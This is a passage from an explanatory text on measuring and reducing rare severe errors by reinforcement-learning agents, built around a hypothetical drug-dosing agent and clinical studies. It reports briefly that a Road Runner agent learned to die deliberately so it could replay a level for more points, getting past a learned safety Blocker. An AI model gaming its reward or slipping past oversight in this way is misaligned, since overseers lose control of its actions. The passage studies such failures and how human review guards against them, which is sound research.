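The method requires every situation in which the agent can fail to have some chance of appearing in the test. If the tester used only kidney patients, the estimate would miss errors in anyone else. Thin coverage is also a problem because a single error can change the estimate sharply. The other patients make up 99 percent of practice but only half of the test, so one error among them has a weight of 1.98 and would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 480.

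Testers often don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) identified them using earlier versions of the same agent, which fail much more often. They trained a network on data from these versions to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation. To find a failure, they drew many starting situations and ran the agent only in the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictions to decide how often to test each kind of situation, and weighted the results as above.

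They tried this on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall was a failure, and on a simulated human body that had to stay standing.

| Runs needed | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

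The first two rows are medians over five agents. The standing agent trained on about 300,000 runs, and random testing would have needed even more runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall once. Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents, because 36 of the 50 versions saved during training never fell in the tests and the testers could not rank those 36.

This method assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final one. If the final agent has a new kind of failure, the network will rate the situations that cause it as safe, the tests will rarely include them, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. If a guided search finds no failures in n trials, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the trials are not a random sample of the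 situations the agent meets in practice. For a dosing agent trained offline, the earlier failures would have to come from a simulator, so they would also reflect the simulator's errors.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on language models, but they get failures from a different source, an unsafe version of the model itself. They create it by shifting the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, and they mix in some of the original model to meet the coverage condition. They then sample answers from this mixture and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it. The estimates match those from brute-force sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. However, each estimate applies only to one exact request, and an innocent rewording can change the rate by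 several orders of magnitude.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test at all. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if p is tiny. They then look at how fast p rises among the riskiest requests and project the trend to a larger number of requests. The steps are:

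1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and note for each the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of that share, ln(1/n) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 fails with probability 1 in 10⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the riskiest request in 10,000 should fail about once in 460 tries (10 to the power 2.67), and the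 riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

In the experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests and not just the riskiest, was too low 72 percent of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a forecast that accurate can still distinguish a model that will probably fail in its first week from one that probably won't.

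Jones and colleagues tested forecasts up to about a thousand times beyond the size of the test set. Each forecast depends on ten data points, so another test set can give a different forecast. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in use resemble those in the test, an assumption that fails if users adapt to the model. A dosing policy that always picks the same dose in the same state has no failure probability to rank, so its developers would need another graded measure, such as how close each recommended dose came to a toxic one.

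### Judging a policy from past records

The methods so far require running the agent. Developers who have only past records can use off-policy evaluation, and one common form of it is again importance sampling. The doctors' policy supplies the test, and the new policy is the practice the developers want to know about. Each past patient gets the weight

w = product over all decisions of π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)

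Each patient's weight, w, is the probability that the new policy would have given exactly the recorded treatments, divided by the probability that the doctors would have given them. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns, G, or Σ wG / Σ w. This estimate is reliable only if the records contain the reasons for the doctors' choices and the developers have estimated the doctors' probabilities well.

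Because the ratios multiply, the weights become extremely unequal. Suppose a policy gives its preferred dose a probability of 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among 14 other doses, while the doctors chose each recorded dose with a probability of 0.5. A patient whose ten recorded doses all match the policy's preferences has a weight of about 926. One mismatch reduces the weight to about 0.7.

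A few patients can therefore determine the whole estimate. The effective sample size measures this, usually as

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size for 100 patients is 100 if their weights are equal, but only about 1.2 if one patient has a weight of 1,000 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1.

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, with an agent that recommends doses of a sedative in intensive care. A patient's return was 1 if they left without delirium, and each occurrence of delirium subtracted 1. The records covered 2,531 admissions to a hospital in Seoul, but the effective sample size was only 3.33.

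| Estimated return (95 percent interval) | Agent | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| From a learned value function | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) | −0.051 (−0.077 to −0.025) |
| From weighting | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | 0.283 (0.249 to 0.313) |

The two methods rank the policies differently. The first interval is narrow, but it reflects only the variation between patients, not errors in the value function. The weighted interval is so wide that it extends above 1, the highest possible return. In a second set of records, from Salzburg, weighting did favour the agent, but the effective sample size was 8 out of 274 admissions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these samples are too small to judge the policy and call for further evaluation before any prospective study.

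The sample shrank because the agent's doses differed from the doctors' and tended to be lower. More records would help, but the problem is inherent in the method. The further a policy departs from past practice, the fewer patients have received similar treatment, and developers usually want a new policy because it differs from what doctors already do.

### Why a good average says little about the tail

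Three patients are too few to estimate an average well, and far too few to estimate how often severe errors happen. If all three did well, the failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent. Calculating CVaR would require data on the worst 5 percent of patients, which is less than one patient in a group of three.

Even a sample of 5,000 decisions by the dosing agent can be misleading. If it includes no severe error, every decision in it gains the same amount, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero even though the average is too high. Measuring the true average to within 0.1 units would take about a million independent decisions, because almost all of the variation comes from the rare losses.

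The dosing agent can have the same average result as a policy that gains less each time but never makes a severe error. So even when the average is accurate, developers also need to report the number of severe errors and an upper bound on their rate. Checks such as the lactate test for toxic mimicry can expose a dangerous response, but they don't measure how often severe errors happen.

### What to report when records do not cover an action

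Weighting can't evaluate a treatment that no doctor gave. A patient model built from the records can, but only by relying on outcomes its developers assumed. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines how much these assumptions matter in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used model based on MIMIC-III. The model has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, and a policy's value is the share of patients who survive. Only about 13 percent of the state-treatment combinations occur more than 20 times in the records. For the rest, the model by default assumes that the treatment has the average effect of the well-recorded treatments in that state. An alternative setting assumes that the patient dies.

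| Policy | Chance of using a rarely recorded treatment | Survival if those treatments are fatal | Survival if they are average | Highest survival the records allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 0% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Clinicians | 48% | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Random choice | 99% | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Under the default setting, choosing treatments at random looks as good as the clinicians' choices. Alif and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for each policy instead of one number. The fatal setting gives the lower end, which holds however well the rare treatments actually work, and the average setting gives the upper end, which holds if those treatments have no hidden benefit over the usual ones.

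One policy is then reliably better than another only if the lower end of its range is above the upper end of the other's. When at least one policy used rarely recorded treatments, 46 percent of comparisons passed this test. Without the assumption of no hidden benefit, only 6.6 percent did. Alif and colleagues want developers to list these two groups separately and to state how often each policy chooses a treatment that is not well recorded.

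The intervals account only for missing treatments. On a simulator where the true outcomes were known, comparisons that passed the test were never wrong when the model had the exact probabilities for the well-recorded treatments. When the model estimated those probabilities from a limited number of patients, about 10 percent of the comparisons that passed were wrong. Leaving diabetes status out of the model's data raised that share to 44 percent.

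If every decision outside the records might be a severe error, the dosing agent's average gain could be negative once more than one in 5,001 of its decisions is outside the records, even if it makes no errors elsewhere.

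## Training a policy to avoid severe errors

Developers who find that an agent makes too many severe errors can change what it maximises or restrict what it may do. Changing the objective helps only if the training data contain enough errors to learn from, while restrictions require a person or program that can recognise a dangerous action before the agent takes it.

### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a severe error happens and train the agent as before. The dosing agent's reward already subtracts 5,000 units for a severe error, which is the true size of the harm, but developers can set the penalty higher to make the agent more careful.

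Suppose the agent could also learn a cautious policy, which gains only 0.4 units per decision and makes a severe error once in a million decisions. With a penalty of X units, the average returns over an episode of 1,000 decisions are about

original policy: 1,000 − 0.1X

cautious policy: 400 − 0.001X

The two are equal when X is about 6,060, so the agent switches only if the penalty exceeds that value, which is roughly a fifth above the true cost. A penalty of 6,000 would be too small to make it switch.

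A penalty for severe errors has an effect only if such errors occur in training. Even then, the agent takes a dangerous action whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty.

### The AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried a penalty on the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. It had learned from the MIMIC-III records, receiving a positive reward if a patient survived for 90 days and a negative one if the patient died. The researchers used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards that a program can detect from a patient's measurements and doses.

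| Hazard | Decision points where it could occur | How often clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| A: little or no treatment despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| B: maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: no fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| D: maximum fluid despite adequate blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

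They then subtracted 30 points wherever a clinician's recorded decision matched a hazard, and retrained the system. They found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was large enough to change the policy.

Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions at 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 at the same points, and the retrained version recommended 18,929. The penalty removed 1,150 hazardous recommendations, a little under 6 percent of the original system's total. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, but part of that drop is the new penalties themselves.

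Festor and colleagues don't directly explain why almost 19,000 remained, but their results suggest some possible reasons. One is that a 30-point penalty is small when the policy's estimated value is close to 100. The system will still recommend a hazardous dose if it estimates that the dose improves a patient's prospects by more than 30 points.

Confounding may also make Hazard A, which accounts for most of the clinicians' hazardous decisions, look beneficial. The patients clinicians left untreated tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so they were more likely to survive anyway. The apparent benefit of not treating them would offset some of the penalty.

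Some of the counted decisions were probably not mistakes. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but they acknowledge that some end-of-life patients remained and distorted what the system learned. Doctors may also deliberately raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages, and the program would count this as hazard B. The system also has to give the same recommendation to patients just above and just below a blood pressure limit if it treats them as in the same state.

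Retraining with a range of larger penalties would help separate these explanations. If the original penalty was too small, the count should keep falling as the penalty rises. The count measures only recommendations, and only on the training records, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would prevent harm to new patients.

### A budget for severe errors

It is hard to say how many units a severe error should cost, and often easier to say how many errors are tolerable. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It has a reward, a separate cost, and a budget d for the average total cost of an episode:

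maximise average return, subject to average cost ≤ d

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which converts cost into reward:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average return and cost.
2. Improve the policy on the combined reward, reward − λ × cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost is above the budget, and lower it (but never below zero) if the cost is under the budget.
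4. Repeat.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". The designer doesn't have to choose this penalty because the algorithm searches for the right value.

The search for λ can be unstable. Suppose the dosing agent's reward counts only gains, its cost counts severe errors, and its budget is 0.05 errors per episode. The original policy averages 0.1 errors per episode and the cautious one 0.001. While λ is below 6,060, the original policy scores higher but exceeds the budget, so λ rises. Above 6,060, the cautious policy scores higher and is far under the budget, so λ falls. If these were the only two policies, the agent would keep switching between them.

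Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw similar swings in simulated robots. They found that λ reacts late and then overshoots because it accumulates past violations. Their method also adjusts λ according to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, as many industrial controllers do. This damped the swings and greatly reduced violations during training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes training that alternates between violations and excessive caution. It also finds that giving each state its own multiplier makes the swings worse unless developers add a stabilising term.

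A more basic weakness is that the budget applies only to the average. The dosing agent could meet its budget by using the original policy for about half its patients and the cautious policy for the rest.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on three tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach targets without touching hazards. In the worst 10 percent of episodes, the average safety penalty was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the allowed limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average across all episodes, so the problem wasn't confined to the worst ones. The clearest example of a policy that met the limit on average but had severe failures came from an algorithm called CPO. Its average penalty was 19 against a limit of 25, but the average in its worst 10 percent of episodes was 139. CPO also earned a return of only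 2.9, while the best algorithms on that task earned more than 25.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints, including some that targeted the tail directly. On the navigation task with many hazards, return collapsed before the tail came within budget. But on tasks where a simulated robot had to run without breaking a speed limit, several methods, including ordinary multipliers with a lower budget, produced safe tails and good returns.

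Their explanation is that a method can control the tail only if episodes that are both safe and rewarding happen often. The successes were all running tasks and the failures were all navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Still, developers can easily check whether the agent's attempts include safe and useful episodes. If they can't find any, tightening the constraint will probably just produce an agent that does nothing useful.

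Another approach tells the agent how much of its budget is left, so it can become more careful as the budget runs out. In a simulated car task in *Saute RL* (2022), 1 percent of episodes had a safety cost above about 64 under a standard multiplier method. With the remaining budget added to the state, that figure fell to 0, and the task reward fell only from 2.91 to 2.81. But the same idea failed on Tetteh and Fleming's crowded navigation task, as the other constraints did.

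### Maximising the worst 5 percent

Developers can also make the training objective depend on the worst outcomes. For example, they can train an agent to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 5 percent level, which is its average return over the worst 5 percent of episodes.

| | Original policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per right decision | 1 | 0.4 |
| Severe errors | 1 in 10,000 decisions | 1 in 1,000,000 decisions |
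| Average return per episode | about 500 | about 395 |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | about −4,500 | about 300 |
| Average of the worst 0.1 percent | about −9,800 | about −4,600 |

Under the original policy, 9.5 percent of episodes contain a severe error, so all of the worst 5 percent do. Most of them end at −4,001, and the few with two or more errors bring the average down to about −4,500. Under the cautious policy, only 0.1 percent of episodes contain an error. They end at about −4,600, and the other 4.9 percent end at 400:

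(0.1 × −4,600 + 4.9 × 400) / 5 = 300

The cautious policy's average return is about 105 units lower, but its average over the worst 5 percent of episodes (the 5 percent CVaR) is about 4,800 units higher. An agent that maximises CVaR would choose the cautious policy at any level below about 83 percent. The policy can still make severe errors when its CVaR is positive, because the 5 percent CVaR averages each bad episode with 49 good ones.

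The standard training method is the CVaR policy gradient:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Find the return that separates the worst 5 percent from the rest.
3. Discard all the episodes above this threshold.
4. Make the actions in the remaining episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return falls below the threshold.

The method wastes most of its data, because it discards 95 of every 100 episodes, including all the good ones. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that early in training, some of those good episodes went well because the agent happened to choose better actions, which the method never learns from.

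Even the episodes it keeps may be useless. If the worst returns are all equal, none of them falls below the threshold, and the policy doesn't change. This would often happen to the dosing agent, because in about 60 percent of batches of 100 episodes, the five worst would each contain exactly one severe error and end at −4,001.

### Learning from the other 95 percent

Mead and colleagues train on every episode but cap its return. With a cap of 400, an episode that earns 1,000 counts as 400, so large gains can no longer make up for severe errors. The original dosing policy then averages about −43 and the cautious one 395, so ordinary training on the capped returns would favor the cautious policy.

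This provably gives the same best policy as CVaR if the cap equals that policy's 5 percent threshold. Nobody knows that threshold in advance, so the algorithm starts with a low cap and moves it towards the current policy's threshold after each batch.

In one test, an agent had to cross a maze by a short route past a guard or a longer, safe one. With return capping, the agent learned the safe route in all six runs. With the standard CVaR method it never reached the goal, and with a stronger version it learned the safe route in two runs out of six. But return capping's success depended heavily on the lowest cap allowed. When that was too high, the agent settled on the short route and never discovered the safe one.

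Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, train a network to predict the whole distribution of returns. An agent can update these predictions after each step, as it does with ordinary value estimates, so it also learns from successful episodes. In their own maze, the new method chose the safe route in every run, while return capping earned high returns but missed the safe route in some runs. The new method was also the only one that almost always chose the safe side in a modified moon-landing game. Luo and Delage have not shown that the new updates always converge.

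Other methods also learn more from each episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) replays an episode as though the agent had started with a different running total. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) learns from data that earlier policies collected, though this makes tuning harder.

None of this helps with errors that hardly ever occur in training. In one of Mead and colleagues' mazes, the guard was present 20 percent of the time, so the agent met the danger often. The cautious dosing policy makes a severe error about once in 1,000 episodes, so about nine in ten batches of 100 episodes would contain none. Developers would need a simulator that produces dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice.

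### Conservative estimates from records

Conservative Q-learning counters the tendency of offline agents to overestimate actions that are rare in the records. It adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + β × [ln Σ exp q(s, a) − q(s, recorded action)]

The sum runs over all available actions, and the largest estimates dominate it. Suppose the doctor's recorded dose has an estimated value of 1 and a dose nobody gave has a value of 3. The extra term lowers the higher estimate and raises the recorded dose's estimate, so the unrecorded dose gradually loses its advantage unless the data contain evidence for it.

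The number β sets the strength of this effect. A larger value makes the agent more averse to risk, as Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) explain in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Developers can't try the resulting policies on patients, so they also have to choose β from the records.

The method penalises treatments with little evidence in the records, so it marks down a good treatment that doctors rarely tried and does little against a harmful one that they used often. For example, clinicians left low blood pressure untreated (Hazard A) in 54 percent of cases, so the records contain plenty of examples and the penalty does little to steer a conservative agent away from this error.

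### Learning which states are dead ends

Past records may show which treatments to avoid, even though they are a poor guide to the best one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looks for dead ends, which it defines as states after which the patient will die whatever the later treatment. A dead end can begin many hours before death.

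They train two networks on the same records. The D-network gets a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. The R-network gets +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither uses a discount. With perfect estimates, the D-network's value for a treatment, written Q_D, has a simple meaning:

−Q_D(s, a) = the probability of death after treatment a, even if every later treatment is the best available

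Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is "secure" if it never chooses a treatment more often than the remaining chance of survival:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

For example, if a treatment has an 80 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. That is still far too often for an agent that acts alone. In practice, the method flags a treatment when its estimated risk of death is at least 25 percent and its estimated chance of recovery is at most 75 percent. It flags a patient's state when the median treatment meets both conditions.

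The networks were trained on MIMIC-III records of patients with sepsis and tested on 2,660 other patients who survived and 282 who died. Twenty-four hours before death, the networks flagged more than 12 percent of the treatments given to the patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6 percent. Because survivors were far more common, even this low rate would make a large share of the flags false. If each patient contributed one decision, about 34 flags would be correct and 16 would be false.

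Fatemi and colleagues argue that different treatment might have saved some of the patients who died. Patients who lived and patients who died looked similar before their first flag, and the networks rated other available treatments as safer than those the patients received. But those ratings are the networks' own estimates, with no conservative penalty to correct for overestimation. Some of the patients who died had also stopped active treatment at their own request. The flags are therefore better evidence that a patient is in danger than that the treatment caused the danger. Fatemi and colleagues intend them as warnings for clinicians and say that nobody should withhold care on the basis of the flags alone.

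Killian and colleagues later combined this method with CVaR and conservative Q-learning. Their version judges each treatment by its worst predicted outcomes, which made warnings appear 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20 percent.

### Shields that remove actions

A shield is a program that checks each action and removes the unsafe ones before the agent chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one by creating a model of the environment and calculating the risk of every action in every state. The shield then gives the agent a list of the actions whose risk is below a chosen limit. In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery floor near lava, with the risk limit set at 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The shield kept the agent some distance from the edge, because an agent that slips at the edge has no safe action left. A shield that looked only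 one step ahead would not detect this danger.

Shields can prevent severe errors with very little loss of return if the danger is easy to recognise. Suppose all of the dosing agent's severe errors happen in one situation, which makes up 1 percent of its decisions. A shield that leaves the dose unchanged in that situation loses about 10 units of return per episode but prevents every severe error. The average return rises from 500 to 990, compared with 395 for the cautious policy. If the shield misses the situation one time in ten, the average is still about 940, but the worst 5 percent of episodes average roughly zero.

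The shield works the same way regardless of how the agent learned its policy. In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones. According to the paper, the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when.

The four hazard definitions already provide such a model for the AI Clinician. A shield based on them could have removed all 18,929 hazardous recommendations. But it would also have recommended treatment for dying patients who had chosen comfort care and blocked high doses for the few patients who needed them, so it would need exceptions for both groups.

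### Learning from a person who blocks

When nobody can write the rules down, a person can teach them by example. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari games:

1. A person watched the agent play a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and gave the agent a penalty for trying it.
2. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions.
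3. The Blocker took over, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that Saunders and colleagues had rewarded for causing catastrophes.

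Without a Blocker, agents in Pong and Road Runner never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything they could earn in an episode. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes as long as it kept learning. The attempts stopped when Saunders and colleagues froze its network and made it always take its preferred action.

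Road Runner was harder because there are many ways to lose a life, and because dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level for more points. An early Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing similar. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. The final rate was 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but it never reached zero.

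All of these catastrophes were ones that a person could prevent at the last moment. A dosing error that builds up over several hours would be much harder to block. The method also needs a lot of human time:

human time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The figure is low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Teaching a Blocker this way takes longer when the agent is already better, because severe errors are rarer. With an agent that already avoided most catastrophes, the same training set would have taken about 110 days. The dosing agent makes a severe error once in 10,000 decisions, so 120 examples would require 1.2 million decisions. If a clinician needed a minute to check each one, that would take more than two years without a break.

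Saunders and colleagues suggested asking the person only in dangerous or unfamiliar situations. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several later methods that build on this idea, mostly from robotics. ThriftyDAgger uses novelty and risk to decide when a person should step in. RLIF gives a negative reward when a person intervenes, so the person's correction doesn't have to be close to the best action. HIL-SERL stores the corrections and trains the robot on them along with its own experience.

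These systems generally still need an operator to watch the robot, decide when to take over and supply the right action. *UniIntervene++* gives those tasks to a second agent that learns alongside the robot, and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

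## A rule for choosing to act, ask or advise

Training and shields make severe errors rarer but seldom rule them out, so someone still has to decide which actions need a person's approval. A simple rule compares the average harm from the agent's mistakes with the burden of having a person check. Most of the difficulty is in estimating these two quantities.

### Acting or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out the basic rule for LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar and used that probability to decide whether to open it.

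The program can act or not, and the action can be right or wrong for this user, which makes four outcomes. Each has a value u. If the action is right with probability p, the averages are

acting: p × u(act, right) + (1 − p) × u(act, wrong)

not acting: p × u(don't act, right) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, wrong)

Only the differences matter. Let B be the gain from a right action, u(act, right) − u(don't act, right), and C the loss from a wrong one, u(don't act, wrong) − u(act, wrong). Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

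p > C / (C + B)

B and C can change with the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help then does more harm.

This is the earlier rule for language models that may decline to answer, with λ = C/B. For the dosing agent, B is 1 and C is 5,000, so the threshold is about 0.9998, just below the agent's 0.9999.

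Doctors have had the same formula for decades. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm, where H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. They warn that the formula counts outcomes twice if the definition of the disease includes the outcome that treatment should prevent.

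Developers could make a similar mistake with the dosing agent. Suppose half of all large overdoses injure the patient. Developers can calculate the expected harm by multiplying the rate of all large overdoses by the average harm per overdose, or the rate of overdoses that cause injury by the full harm of an injury. If they multiply the lower rate by the lower harm, they will underestimate the expected harm by half.

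### Asking as a third option

Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user. Asking is less annoying than taking an unwanted action, but worse than simply taking a wanted one. It is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the action is intermediate, so the single threshold becomes two. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

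Suppose the dosing agent can ask a clinician who always approves right changes and always stops wrong ones, at a cost of c units per question. Asking is worth pB − c on average, so the agent should

ask rather than do nothing if p > c/B

act rather than ask if p > 1 − c/C

If asking a question loses 0.1 units, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.99998. The agent's 0.9999 lies between them, so it should ask. Its errors lose 0.5 units per decision on average, five times the loss from asking. As the loss from asking rises, the thresholds move closer together. They meet at about 1 unit, and from there asking is never the best choice.

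In this example, the clinician can only stop a wrong change. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, study voice assistants whose users can also answer with the right instruction, so a question still earns the full gain. Acting is then better than asking if

p ≥ 1 − c / (B + C)

If a correct action gains 1 and asking a question loses 0.3, the assistant needs to be 85 percent sure to act without asking when a mistake would lose 1, and 97 percent sure when it would lose 10. The same evidence can therefore justify reading out the weather but not placing an order.

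Latif and colleagues also tested a separate decision step based on who spoke, whether they were addressing the assistant and how risky the action is. On recorded audio, this step cut the share of overheard speech that the assistant acted on from 41 percent to between 7 and 10 percent. The assistant still served 83 to 85 percent of valid requests, assuming its questions got useful answers.

An agent may also be able to search for the answer before asking anyone. In an example in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy asks at once if submitting a question costs 1.5 units or less. If the cost is 3, it searches first and asks after one failed attempt. If the cost is 60, it asks after six failed attempts.

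A diagnostic test is the medical equivalent of a question. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived one threshold between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating without a test. Both depend on how reliable the test is. A reviewer is like an imperfect test, because reviewers miss some errors and reject some good proposals.

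### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Let e be the probability that a proposal is a severe error, k the reviewer's catch rate, f the false rejection rate and c the cost of one review. The average values per decision are

acting: (1 − e)B − eC

advising: (1 − e)(1 − f)B − e(1 − k)C − c

Subtracting one from the other shows that advising is better when

k × e × C > c + f × (1 − e) × B

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the gains lost to false rejections. The formula assumes that rejecting a good action loses its whole gain. If the clinician usually makes the right change a few minutes later, a false rejection loses less, and review is worthwhile in more cases.

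With a catch rate of 0.95 and a false rejection rate of 0.05, review of the dosing agent prevents 0.475 units of harm per decision and forfeits 0.05 units of gain. It therefore pays only if it costs less than about 0.425 units. Worse reviewers have to be cheaper:

| Catch rate | False rejection rate | Highest cost at which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
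| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The reviewer in the last row is useless even if the review is free.

If the reviewer in the first row carries a penalty of 0.1 units per decision, the average return rises from 500 to about 825 units per episode. The share of episodes with a severe error falls from 9.5 to 0.5 percent.

Even such a good reviewer can't make a poor agent usable. With a perfect reviewer, a proposal with a 10 percent chance of being right was worth showing. But this reviewer misses one severe error in 20, so each severe error the agent proposes still causes an average loss of 250 units after review, and a proposal has to be at least 99.66 percent likely to be right to be worth showing.

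The inequality also assumes that the reviewer never introduces new errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops this assumption and uses r, the probability that a decision is wrong after review. If L is the loss from an error, review then pays only if

e > r + c/L

At 0.1 units per review, reviewing the dosing agent's decisions is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 12,500 contains a severe error after review. A clinician who works out each dose from scratch and makes a severe error once in 10,000 decisions would use up those units without making dosing safer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove a similar result for accuracy, that handing over a set of cases helps only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases.

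A small change in the reviewer's assumed success rate can greatly change how many cases need review. *READY or Not*, a 2026 study of company agents, set reliability targets and calculated how many cases a person would have to review to meet them. When the study lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 0.90 to 0.80, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 policies analyzed sent every case to a person.

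The catch rate may also fall as the number of reviews rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human reviewers who tire as they check a coding agent's actions, and finds that safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its actions for review. Designers should therefore use the catch rate they expect at the planned workload.

### Asking only in selected cases

So far every decision has carried the same risk. In the shield example, by contrast, all of the dosing agent's severe errors fall in a recognisable 1 percent of its decisions, where it errs once in 100. With the same reviewer at 0.1 units per review, the average returns are:

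| Arrangement | Return per episode |
|---|---|
| Act on every decision | 500 |
| Advise on every decision | 825 |
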